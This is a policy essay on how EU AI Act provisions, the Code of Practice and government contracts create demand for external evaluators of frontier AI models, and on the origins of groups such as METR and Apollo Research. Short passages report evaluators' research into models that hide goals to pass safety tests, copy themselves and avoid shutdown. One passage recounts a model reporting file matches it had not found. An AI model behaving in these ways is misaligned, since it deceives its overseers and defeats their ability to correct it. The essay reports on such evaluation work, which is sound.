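*Article 92* lets the European Commission's AI Office test a model itself when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether a provider complies, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this. The developer has to give them access but does not choose them, so any work for outside evaluators under Article 92 would be another government purchase.

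Those experts could see far more than most outsiders do. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), their access can include the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also order the developer to stop logging what the testers do. It can recruit experts through an open call and keep a standing list of them. Like the UK's dynamic purchasing system, the list would help small evaluators because they could join before a particular job came up.

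The same regulation could force evaluators to choose between AI companies and the Commission as customers. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as contracts with the company under investigation. A contract does not automatically rule an expert out, but SecureBio, which has AI companies as customers, might be harder to appoint than a university group that has none.

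Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act intentionally or negligently, or refuses access for an evaluation, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

The Commission cannot fine a developer just for failing to hire an evaluator, but hiring one could still be a cheap way to reduce the risk of a fine. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a €600 million fine has an expected cost of €600,000, the same as the Commission's yearly budget for its whole CBRN lot. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under a code when it sets the amount of a fine, so a developer that followed the code would presumably pay less.

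### What signatories of the Code promise

The Code of Practice has a Safety and Security chapter for developers of models with systemic risk (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). A signatory must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test its model in addition to its own tests, unless one of two exceptions applies.

The duty applies to each systemic risk separately. Signatories must always consider CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, and must also look for other risks. Few evaluators know both virology and hacking, so a developer might need several for one model.

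To qualify, an evaluator needs to meet three conditions:

- It has significant expertise in the risk, along with the technical skill and experience to evaluate models.
- It has suitable information security.
- It has agreed to protect commercial secrets, if it needs to see any.

The experience requirement makes it harder, but not impossible, for a new organisation to qualify. For testing teams in general, a relevant PhD, three years' work in the field or having developed a widely used test count as signs of competence under the Code. Experienced researchers who left a developer to found an evaluator could probably qualify within weeks, while a founder who entered the field because of the Code would probably need to hire people with that experience.

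The evaluator must also be independent, which the Code defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Being paid for one evaluation presumably doesn't count as dependence, because otherwise only unpaid evaluators could do the work. But the Code does not limit how much of an evaluator's income may come from one customer. An evaluator that earns 10% of its income from OpenAI probably counts as independent, and one that earns 80% probably does not. The AI Office's July 2026 workshop on scoring evaluators' independence addressed this sort of question.

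The developer has to give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version matters because safeguards may make a model refuse questions about weapons that it could otherwise answer. Evaluators should also get enough computing power and engineering support. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs from the tests without the evaluators' express permission.

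The Code does not set a fee, and a signatory may not have to pay anyone, because the definition of an independent evaluator does not clearly exclude government bodies. The UK and US institutes already test models before release, and a developer could argue that these tests meet the requirement, at least for the risks they cover. An early draft explicitly named a government body, the AI Office, as a possible tester alongside "appropriate third-party evaluators", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. If the Commission accepts government tests, the Code will create less paid work than its wording suggests.

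After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, again including versions with fewer safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Free access lowers evaluators' costs but provides no income, so it would help a university group or a non-profit with donors more than a start-up that has to sell its work.

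### The two exceptions

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model, called the safe reference model, must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the full risk assessment. The new model must not score higher on benchmarks of general or risk-relevant abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. It must also have no new way to cause serious harm. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model would often qualify. Developers can therefore release many products without hiring outside evaluators, and outside testing is concentrated on releases that advance the frontier.

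The second exception is for a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early (the Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days) and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

This is close to what the think tank interface proposed during drafting. It wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search (20 business days), partly to give new evaluation organisations the certainty they needed to enter the market. But the Code offers the public call only as an example of an early search, so developers have some room to argue that a less public search was enough.

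### If no evaluator is available in time

Suppose a signatory plans to release a model in twelve weeks, and the model is clearly stronger than the company's last one, both in general and at hacking. The company cannot call it "similarly safe", because the increase in its benchmark scores is not minor. The company therefore needs outside evaluators for all four of the risks that every signatory must consider, and for any others it has found.

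The company opens a public call at once. The call closes after four weeks, leaving eight weeks until release. If a qualified evaluator has applied, the company has time to agree a contract, allow 20 business days for the tests and still spend a few weeks on the results. The duty then applies, so the company can't skip the tests just because they are inconvenient.

If nobody qualified has applied, the company may release the model without using an outside evaluator. It does not have to postpone the release, repeat the search or ask the AI Office for permission. It still has to run its own tests and explain in its report to the AI Office why it used no outside evaluator.

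The missing evaluation could still delay the release. Suppose the company's own tests put the model just below the highest level of hacking ability it considers acceptable. The company might release the model if an outside evaluator agreed with that result. Without an outside evaluation, it has to allow for something its own testers missed, and that allowance may put the model over the limit. The company would then have to add safeguards and assess the model again. A model far below the limit would not be delayed in this way.

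The AI Office may not learn why a company used no outside evaluators until after the model is released. The full report is normally due by the day the model goes on the market, but the office can let a company acting in good faith send it up to 15 business days later. The company must still send an interim report without delay. That report must state whether outside evaluators influenced the decision to release, but the explanation of why there were none can wait for the full report.

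If the company had begun its search only two weeks before the release, it could hardly claim to have looked early. It would have broken its promise under the Code, but it would not necessarily have violated the Act. To avoid a fine, it would need to convince the Commission that its own tests still met the requirements of Article 55.

The harder cases fall between these two. A qualified evaluator might respond to the call but be busy until a month after the release, or ask for twice what the company wants to pay. The Code doesn't specify whether the company has "failed to appoint" an evaluator in these cases. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which suggests that refusing a reasonable price would not count as failing to appoint one. The month's wait is less clear, since under a strict reading the company couldn't sell its product until an evaluator was available.

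The second exception also makes demand depend on supply. Signatories can do without an evaluator for a risk if they cannot find a qualified one, but they can no longer claim this exception once a single qualified organisation offers to do the work. A new evaluator could therefore create some demand for its own services by answering public calls, although a developer might still prefer a better-known competitor.

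### Who signed, and how much work it could mean

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Anthropic is also on the European Commission's list of signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that matters for evaluators. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance in other ways.

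Many signatories do not make models powerful enough for the testing duty to apply. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models. They also warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the 10²⁵ threshold and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones.

Their assumption allows a rough estimate of the market. If each company released two clearly stronger models a year and bought one outside evaluation for each of the four risks, there would be 40 to 120 evaluations a year. DSIT's first contract with Pattern Labs cost about £24,000 a week, so four weeks of testing at that rate would cost nearly £100,000. The market would then be worth about £4–12 million a year. This is more than the Commission's purchases, at about £2.6 million a year, but less than DSIT committed in its twelve contracts from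 July 2024 to July 2025. The market would be smaller if governments did some of the tests for free, or larger if developers ordered uplift studies.

### Enforcement so far

Developers have had to comply with Article 55 since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish them for ignoring it. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Even then, a Commission official spoke of keeping up a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

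The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which seems more likely because 29 August was a Saturday. In one set of requests, the office asked about safety, security and independent external evaluations. The Commission has not named the recipients, but the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

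A developer that had used no outside evaluator would now have to explain why to a regulator that can fine it. This is probably the strongest pressure the EU has put on developers to hire evaluators, but it came too late to have prompted the founding of any evaluator between 2023 and 2025, unless its founders expected it.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the first test of the rules' enforcement. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). No fines or Article 92 evaluations are publicly known.

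Some organisations want the Commission to act faster. Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups sent it a letter urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She may well be right, but SaferAI belongs to the consortium that builds CBRN tests for the Commission, so stricter enforcement could bring it more work.

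### Have developers hired anyone because of the Code?

The best evidence would be in the reports that signatories send to the AI Office. If outside evaluators tested a model, the developer must explain why it chose them and include their available reports, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office should therefore know which developers hired evaluators after August 2025, but the public mostly does not, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risks.

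If the Code made a difference, signatories such as Google and OpenAI should have increased their use of outside evaluators after August 2025 more than Meta, which didn't sign. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the Code's requirements with the practices of eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies. But a comparison at one date can't show which developers changed their practices. OpenAI and Anthropic had also given ARC Evals access to their models by 2023, two years before the Code existed, so some of the difference between signatories and other developers predates the Code.

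Apollo Research cited growing demand in January 2026, five months after the duties began to apply. The timing is a further hint that the duties increased demand, but demand would also have grown if developers were voluntarily buying more tests.

### Laws and promises outside the EU

Rules elsewhere tend to favour audits of companies, or require no outside work at all.

| Rule | What outsiders would do | Is it compulsory? |
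|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Test the model for each systemic risk | For signatories, with exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit developers every year | From 2028 |
| California SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | Certify developers' models | No |
| California AB 1405, as proposed in 2025 | Register before working as AI auditors | For auditors, not developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing, because lawmakers removed the audit clause | No |
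| White House accord | Audit AI companies | No |

Illinois is the most promising market for auditors because the work would recur every year, whether or not a company had released a model, so a founder could plan around it. But the first audits are not due until 2028, so a company started in 2024 to serve only this market would need four years of other income.

Neither of California's two proposals would have required developers to hire outside evaluators. SB 813 would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if a state-approved private body certified their models, but they could have declined if they thought the protection wasn't worth the cost. AB 1405 would have set rules for AI auditors, which might have made buyers trust them more. New York's RAISE Act at one point required annual outside audits, but lawmakers removed the requirement before the Act reached its final form.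 An evaluator that had based its plans on the earlier text would have lost its market even though the risks had not changed.

The White House accord of September 2026 came after the organizations in question were founded. A company that breaks its promise under the accord to use auditors faces embarrassment but no fine. The accord could still lead to more audits than the EU's rules if companies think keeping the promise will prevent stricter laws.

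The UK, which has spent the most on evaluations, has no frontier AI law. The chairs of the EU's drafting group said that the UK institute "does not even have regulation to enforce". Developers voluntarily let the institute test their models, and no UK rule requires them to hire a private evaluator.

### Auditors and testers

A law requiring audits of companies would create work for different suppliers than a law requiring tests of models, because auditors spend much of their time reading internal documents and interviewing staff. SecureBio would be an obvious choice to test whether a model can help someone grow a virus. A large accounting firm might be better at finding out whether managers ignored the result. Deloitte, which already builds chemistry and biology tests, could offer both services.

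The EU's Code is mainly about testing, but it also requires signatories to review whether their safety framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. They must do this once a year, or sooner if something important changes, and can do it themselves. The Code mentions third-party auditors as one possible source of assurance for a company's board, but only "if available". It also provides for security reviews by independent outsiders, which would suit cybersecurity firms such as Trail of Bits better than organisations that test for deception.

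*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should check the whole organisation as well as test its models, because a company can also cause harm through poor security, bad decisions or its internal use of a model it never releases. On this view, the Code's testing duty covers only part of what an audit needs, and an auditor would have to hire testers or work with them in a consortium. A small evaluator might then earn its money as a subcontractor to a larger auditing firm, much as three organisations do in the Commission's CBRN project.

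### Should outside evaluations be compulsory?

The main argument for a mandate is that nobody should have to rely on a company's own account of whether its product is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues point out that publishing more information would not solve this problem, because some details are legitimately secret and others need an expert to interpret them. Financial auditors deal with the same problem by examining confidential records and publishing a conclusion. A voluntary system also works least well for developers with something to hide, since they are the least likely to invite an auditor in.

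A mandate would also help evaluators plan. An organisation that depends on voluntary contracts can lose its income when a developer changes its mind, and it has a reason to avoid upsetting its customers. Greater certainty for evaluators was part of interface's case for a default duty. The prediction that a mandate would provide it is reasonable, but the Code is a poor test because the second exception removes most of that certainty in fields where evaluators are scarce.

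The first objection is that competent evaluators are too scarce. If a law made every frontier developer hire one next year, the good ones would be overbooked and weaker firms would take the rest of the work. Brundage and colleagues support auditing, but they list expanding it quickly without lowering its quality among the most urgent problems. They describe four levels of assurance, from the best of current practice up to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so nobody could meet a law that required them today. Requiring only the lowest level would mostly make current best practice compulsory, but that might still be worthwhile because it would apply to developers that now do much less.

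The other objection is that mandates encourage box-ticking. A developer that needs a report by a certain date may choose the evaluator who will produce one quickly and cheaply. The evaluator knows it could lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues, who also warn of a "checkbox exercise", suggest accrediting auditors, creating a body to supervise them, and setting standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. These measures would take years to set up and would add costs that large firms can absorb more easily than new ones.

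Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that could gain from compulsory audits, including METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI. They also know better than most how little access outsiders normally get. Among the opponents, Meta had an interest too, because it would have had to pay for the tests, though its complaint about innovation concerned the whole Code. According to the Future of Life Institute, two campaign groups claimed in 2025 that large technology companies had used privileged access to the drafting to weaken the Code. The Commission maintained that all participants had equal opportunities. No public evidence connects the lobbying to the exceptions for outside evaluators.

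The regulator will probably determine how serious the box-ticking problem becomes. A weak report helps a developer only if the AI Office accepts it, and the office needs its own experts to tell weak reports from good ones. In July 2025 the chairs of the drafting group supported a call for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit, but a year later the unit had a little over 40. With so few staff, the office could closely examine perhaps a handful of evaluations each year. That may be enough while only 5 to 15 developers are involved, if they can't predict which evaluations the office will check.

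## Did the new evaluators exist before the demand did?

The two best-known evaluators existed before the demand did. ARC Evals, now called METR, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before the UK government announced its Taskforce, and Apollo Research launched eight weeks before the first known UK contract for evaluations began. Charitable donors funded both. The order is less clear for the evaluators that followed. Pattern Labs, for example, had a government contract before any private funding on record. No founder seems to have named a government customer as the reason for starting, though some clearly expected regulation.

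### Eight organisations

The first table covers organisations that started, or left a parent organisation, between 2022 and 2025. Each one tests frontier models from outside, builds the tests, or has a share in a government contract for such work. The table omits SecureBio, Apart Research and Equistamp because no founding date has turned up for them, which leaves too little known about their origins for a comparison.

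| Organisation | Started | First known funder | First known government contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | 2022 | Not found | European Commission, announced February 2026 |
| METR (first ARC Evals) | 2022; independent from December 2023 | Future of Life Institute, $1,401,000, July 2023 | European Commission, date unknown |
| Apollo Research | Announced 29 May 2023 | Open Philanthropy, $1,535,480, June 2023 | Unnamed government, 2024 |
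| Pattern Labs (now Irregular) | 2023 | Investors led by Sequoia, $80 million, September 2025 | DSIT, February 2024 |
| SaferAI | Probably 2023 | Donors through Manifund, date unknown | European Commission, announced February 2026 |
| Gray Swan | Public launch 16 July 2024 | Not found | DSIT, date unknown |
| Transluce | October 2024 | Not found | European Commission, probably 2026 |
| CeSIA | Announced between May 2024 and February 2025 | Not found | European Commission, 2026 |

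This section covers only some of the new evaluators and probably understates the influence of government demand. The easiest organisations to find are those that published a founding statement, usually to attract donors, staff or customers. A small firm set up to win government contracts has little reason to publish one. Some of the unnamed firms that lost the bidding for DSIT's largest contract could be of this kind.

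METR's *Updates* describes 2023 as the organisation's "first full year of operation", so the team must have started in 2022. It began inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, and became a separate organisation on 4 December 2023. Gray Swan worked out of public view before its launch in July 2024, so its founders may have started well before then. The best clue to SaferAI's start date is an article on AI risk management that its founder, Siméon Campos, published in July 2023, which appears in his OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*.

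The table includes some government contracts that no public notice has revealed. METR reports a technical assistance contract with the AI Office on how to assess loss of control, which is the subject of lot 3 in the Commission's tender. METR is therefore probably one of that lot's suppliers, though not necessarily the lead. METR also lists the UK institute among its donors. If the money came as a grant, that would explain why no UK contract with METR has turned up.

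*CV Segerie 2026* lists Apart Research, Transluce and Equistamp as partners for lot 4, on harmful manipulation. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, and presumably takes part on its behalf.

Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reports income that year from commercial contracts with governments and AI companies. Apollo did not name the governments, but it described an expanded partnership with the UK institute, which makes it more likely that Apollo did the work under Rethink Priorities' February 2024 contract with DSIT.

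### Grants before contracts

Donors were paying for evaluators before the UK government bought its first evaluation. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, awarded Apollo $1,535,480 for start-up costs (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research*, 2023). On 6 July the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, announced a grant of $1,401,000 to ARC's evaluation team (Future of Life Institute, *Alignment Research Center*, 2023).

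The two grants total $2.9 million, or about £2.3 million at $1.30 to the pound. DSIT's first contract with Trail of Bits, which began on 24 July, was worth £164,700, about a fourteenth as much as the grants. DSIT's ten early contracts together were worth only about a sixth more than the grants.

The grants were also better suited to a new organisation. Open Philanthropy paid Apollo to get started, while DSIT paid Trail of Bits for four weeks of particular work, which only a firm with staff already in place could have done. In *Announcing Apollo Research*, the longer version of its launch statement, Apollo estimated that it was $1.4 million short of what it needed for its first year. Open Philanthropy's grant exceeded this by about $135,000, so Apollo could have got through its first year without a government contract.

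Neither grant was necessarily its recipient's first money. Apollo already had "starter funding" from a source it did not name, and ARC had presumably been paying for its evaluation team since 2022. Earlier donations, though, would only mean that these evaluators had operated without government customers for longer.

It may also have been the donors who expected government demand. A funder might pay for an evaluator in 2023 so that governments would have someone to hire in 2025. The short grant descriptions don't mention governments as future customers. The Future of Life Institute wanted measurements that AI companies could "make commitments around", and Open Philanthropy stressed research into whether models are deceptive. But a funder would not normally set out its whole reasoning in a paragraph.

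### Why ARC Evals started

At a conference in early 2023, Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, said it should be "someone's job to look at models and decide if they're going to kill us" (Barnes 2023, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*). Her team was trying to take on that job.

She reasoned that a company might release a catastrophic model for two reasons. It might wrongly believe the model was safe, or it might know the risk but fear that a competitor would do something worse. A reliable test would correct the mistaken belief. It would also ease the competitive pressure if companies agreed in advance to stop, or to add safeguards, when a model got a certain result, because each company would know that its rivals had accepted the same limit.

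The team's first such limit was a model's ability to copy itself to new computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In one trial, text-davinci-003, then among OpenAI's most capable public models, had to improve the program that let it use a computer. It searched a file, got no results, and then summarized matches it had not found. Barnes concluded that the model was too confused to be dangerous in this way, but that a model capable of copying itself and evading shutdown was no longer hard to imagine.

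She said most others in the field were building cheap, automated tests, while her team spent months probing a model by hand. She also said the team had no capacity to study other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and wanted more people to work on them.

Barnes had thought about money too, but she expected it to come from developers. She argued that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model should spend "at least a few percent" of that on checking whether it is dangerous. For a $200 million training run, 3% would be $6 million, more than four times the Future of Life Institute's grant. But her own organisation, METR, has never accepted payment from AI companies. Developers wanted its work, or at least tolerated it, and they give it access to models and free use of them.

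Barnes hoped to write good standards, get some friendly companies to sign up, and only then ask policymakers to make them mandatory. ARC Evals was also considering whether to certify companies that followed its voluntary standards. Its home page at the time listed only Anthropic and OpenAI as partners.

### Why Apollo started

Apollo's founders were worried more narrowly that a model might appear to share its developers' aims while hiding different ones. Apollo Research (2023) argued that "detecting deception in real-world models is the biggest and most tractable step" towards dealing with this. A deceptive model could pass ordinary safety tests, so its developers might not discover the problem until after release. If auditors could catch deception earlier, developers could adjust the model and try again.

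Apollo intended to act as an outside auditor for frontier developers and to offer technical advice on "the drafting of auditing regulations". It needed governments partly to help it get access to the inside of models. Its founders expected that capable models would eventually fool any test that only observes their behaviour, so auditors would have to look inside them, but companies worry that this could expose their secrets. Apollo wanted to work with companies and regulators on ways to grant such access safely.

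In the longer statement, Apollo's founders also considered selling audits, red teaming or tools for examining models, but they worried about the incentives of an auditor that depends on its customers. Ideally, they wrote, Apollo would be "fully funded by philanthropic or public sources". None of the eight organisations came closer, at its founding, to naming a government as a source of income. This is weak evidence that government demand motivated the founders, because they mentioned public money only as a way to avoid commercial pressure and named no programme or tender. In the same post, they asked donors for another $7–10 million.

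At least one reader of the post already expected a market for audits. The reader asked in a comment why Apollo had chosen to be a non-profit when audits would probably be "very lucrative at some point". Apollo replied that it had not yet decided. The reader did not say who would pay for the audits.

Apollo's founders acknowledged that ARC Evals was doing similar work. They compared their "narrow and deep" approach with ARC Evals' broader one, and added that a second team would be worthwhile even if the two were otherwise identical. This still fits the research-gap explanation, because a field with one other team and no paying customers was unlikely to attract founders looking for profit.

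### What the other founders wrote

The next table sorts the eight organisations by the main reason they gave. The METR quotation comes from the Future of Life Institute's grant summary, and the SaferAI quotation comes from Foresight Institute's *Simeon Campos*. The other quotations are the organisations' own words.

| Organisation | Main reason | Wording | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Unanswered research question | "understand how far away we are from dangerous AI" | Within about a year of starting |
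| Apollo Research | Unanswered research question | "detecting deception in real-world models" | At founding |
| FAR.AI | Unanswered research question | "foundational technical research" | Years later |
| Transluce | Unanswered research question | "scalable technology for understanding AI systems" | At founding |
| SaferAI | Expected regulation | "infrastructure for general-purpose AI auditing" | Date unknown |
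| CeSIA | Expected regulation | "adoption of best practices and effective regulation" | At founding |
| Pattern Labs | Demand from developers | "tools to test the most advanced systems" | 2025 |
| Gray Swan | Commercial market | "tools to help companies assess the risks of their AI systems" | At launch |

The statements written at the time deserve more weight than the later ones. FAR.AI's description comes from a funding announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, and covers what the organisation does now, which may differ from what its founders intended in 2022.

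It is hard to tell whether Transluce was founded in response to government demand. *Introducing Transluce* (Steinhardt and Schwettmann, 2024) argued that AI companies "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety" because their commercial interests conflict with the job. That argument supports having outside evaluators, whoever pays them. The founders planned to build tools that use AI to examine other AI systems, publish the code so that anyone could check it, and then work with companies and governments. They also predicted that partnerships with model providers and "government auditors" would become more necessary as regulation grew. They therefore expected governments to need outside evaluators, but free, open tools would be an odd first product if their main aim were to sell to governments.

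Gray Swan's founders wrote for businesses, and described a market of companies that were building language models into their software without a reliable way to stop the models from misbehaving (Gray Swan, 2024). The company launched with an automated testing tool and a language model designed to resist attacks. The founders didn't mention governments at the launch, although two of them had also founded the Center for AI Safety, one of the UK Taskforce's first partners, and so probably knew that at least one government was interested in evaluations.

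Gray Swan has since given a different account in a sponsor's profile for a trade event, saying that it "began by red teaming for frontier labs", including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this led it to build its public competitions. In both accounts private customers came first, though either could be an advertisement for whatever the company was selling at the time.

Pattern Labs was still avoiding publicity in autumn 2024, which explains why no statement from its founding has turned up. In its 2025 funding announcement, the company, by then renamed Irregular, said that companies like OpenAI had set out to make AI powerful and safe, and that it was founded to make AI secure. It offered its tests to those who build or use AI systems. Co-founder Dan Lahav has also spoken about threats that worry governments. In a talk called *The AI Security Landscape*, he and Sella Nevo of RAND urged better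 protection for advanced AI against attackers as capable as nation-states. A founder with these concerns could see both AI companies and security agencies as natural customers.

### What the dates rule out

A government purchase cannot have led to the founding of ARC Evals or Apollo. METR's *Featured Research* dates ARC Evals' evaluation of GPT-4 and Claude, done with the two developers, to 17 March 2023. The first UK contract began four months later, and the UK AI Safety Institute did not announce its first tests of unreleased models until its third progress report, in early 2024. Apollo also launched before the first UK contract, and almost three months before DSIT published it. FAR.AI is older than both, but its age is weaker evidence because it may not have done evaluations from the start.

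It is harder to rule out that the new evaluators expected governments to buy their services. For ARC Evals, the UK Taskforce is not a plausible source of that expectation, because the government announced it in April 2023, when the team was already working with OpenAI and Anthropic. Barnes had also made her founding argument public by then, in a talk that *AI evaluations and standards*, a reading list, dates to 20 March. The AI Act is a possible source, since the EU was already negotiating it, but Barnes spoke of regulation in general and said evaluators could help bring it about.

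Apollo is a closer case, because it launched about a month after the Taskforce. Its founders could have read about the £100 million and concluded that a London evaluator would find a customer nearby. But by 29 May Apollo already had an unusually large starting team, many of whom had worked together before, along with a fiscal sponsor, some funding, and early research results, and a month is very little time to assemble all that. The government had also not yet said that it would pay anyone to test models. The Taskforce can hardly have given the founders the idea, though it may have made them more confident or affected when they announced their plans.

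The timing of METR's separation from ARC is more suggestive. The Taskforce named ARC Evals as a partner on 7 September 2023, and twelve days later ARC Evals announced that it would become independent. It did so by the end of the year, and *METR is hiring*, a job advertisement from after the name change, mentioned "major world governments" among METR's partners. A separate organisation may find it easier to work with governments, and that could have been one reason for the split. Still, twelve days is too short for the partnership to have prompted the decision unless the two sides had already been talking for some time. METR described the split as the end of an incubation period, which suggests that ARC had always expected the team to leave.

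The missing founding date matters most for Pattern Labs. CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* and SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025) both give the year as 2023 but not the month. If Lahav and his co-founder, Omer Nevo, started in the spring, they were in much the same position as Apollo. If they started in November, they could have known that DSIT had already published contracts worth £1.15 million, mostly for cyber evaluations like the ones they went on to sell. The company's registration date would largely settle the question.

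Pattern Labs seems more likely to have started early. DSIT awarded the company its first contract on 15 January 2024, so it must have had something to show by then, which would have been hard to build in a few weeks.

Private funders are known for four of the eight organisations, and Pattern Labs is the only one of the four whose government contract seems to have come before its private funding. Its $80 million from investors became public about 19 months after its DSIT contract began. It probably had earlier investors or customers, since it had staff to pay in 2023, but none has been identified. Even if DSIT was its first paying customer, the founders may not have started the company with DSIT in mind.

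Gray Swan, Transluce and CeSIA all appeared in public after the UK had begun buying evaluations, so government purchases could have influenced any of them. This is less likely for Transluce and CeSIA, which work for the Commission, because of the delay before the first known contract. Transluce launched in October 2024, and work on the only lot of the Commission's tender with a known start date began 15 months later, in January 2026. Founders attracted by government purchases would more likely have pursued DSIT's contracts, which were available immediately. DSIT's published awards don't include Transluce or CeSIA, although either might have bid and lost.

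If purchases quickly drew in new founders, the table should also include several evaluators founded in 2025, after DSIT had committed most of its £14.3 million. It includes none, perhaps partly because young organisations are hard to find and DSIT's competitions were easy to miss.

### Founders who expected regulation

SaferAI and CeSIA are the most likely of the eight to have been founded because rules were expected. The Foresight Institute describes SaferAI as working on infrastructure for auditing general-purpose AI, which is useful mainly if somebody will carry out audits. Campos also worked on AI risk management standards with European and international standards bodies. Companies can use European standards to show that they comply with the AI Act, so he was evidently preparing for the Act to take effect.

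CeSIA's founders put policy at the centre of their plans. In *Announcing CeSIA*, they described AI safety as a coordination problem and hoped that greater awareness would lead to better regulation. They wanted to focus on France and Europe, citing the AI summit France was about to host and their own part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice.

A founder who expects regulation, though, may want either to sell services to the companies that have to comply or to influence what the rules require. CeSIA's announcement fits the second motive better. SaferAI fits it at least as well, since it advises on standards and publishes ratings of developers' risk management. Manifund, a platform where donors fund charitable projects, describes a grant to SaferAI for general support and for hiring two machine learning researchers. An organisation that relies on donations while trying to improve a law is responding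 to the law, but not yet to government demand in the sense of money that reaches evaluators.

SaferAI has since moved closer to selling services. Campos (2025) writes in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI advises governments, safety institutes and companies, and that it helped the technology company G42 write its risk management framework. He does not say which of this work was paid. SaferAI later received a share of the Commission's CBRN contract. None of this shows what Campos expected when he started, and a grant application from 2023 would be better evidence.

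A founder who openly connects a new organisation with compulsory audits appears only after the period covered by the table. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes independent audits of frontier AI. He told Fortune in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that regulation or international agreements could force AI companies to employ independent auditors. By then the Code's duties had applied for five months, so he was extending a trend that the founders of 2023 would have had to predict.

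### Evaluators who helped to create the demand

Several of these organisations tried to influence governments long before any government is known to have paid them. ARC Evals sent comments to a US government inquiry into AI accountability in June 2023. According to Apollo Research's *About*, Apollo gave the UK Taskforce policy recommendations that year and presented its work at the AI Safety Summit. Apollo, SaferAI and CeSIA all took part in developing the EU's Code of Practice. Segerie claims some of his recommendations appear word for word in the final draft.

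The Code resembles what Barnes had hoped for in early 2023. Evaluators showed that tests were possible, some companies agreed to them voluntarily, and officials then wrote a duty to use outside evaluators into a document with some legal weight. It is unclear how much the evaluators contributed to that duty. No known document connects the duty to a proposal from any of the eight, and the think tank interface, which does not sell evaluations, also argued for it.

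If evaluators did contribute to the demand, its growth and theirs would be related even if no founder had ever responded to a tender. An evaluator founded in 2022 to answer a research question could have persuaded a government that it needed evaluations, then been one of the few organisations able to supply them. ARC Evals comes close to this pattern. It had no known government customer when it started, the Taskforce invited it to help within about a year, and it now has a contract with the AI Office on the kind of risk it first studied.

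## How does government money compare with evaluators' other income?

Where figures are available, government contracts are much smaller than the funding evaluators have received from donors and investors. METR calls its contract with the AI Office a small part of its income, and Apollo Research's likely contract with the UK institute in 2024 would have covered about a month of its costs. A small contract could still be valuable if it helped an evaluator win other customers, but the evidence that this happens is mixed.

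### Six evaluators compared

An empty cell in the table means that no figure or statement has turned up. The organisation may still have had income of that kind.

| Evaluator | Governments | Donors | AI developers | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | AI Office contract, "a small part" of income (2026) | $1,401,000 (2023); about $17 million, second-hand figure (2024) | No money; free model use | |
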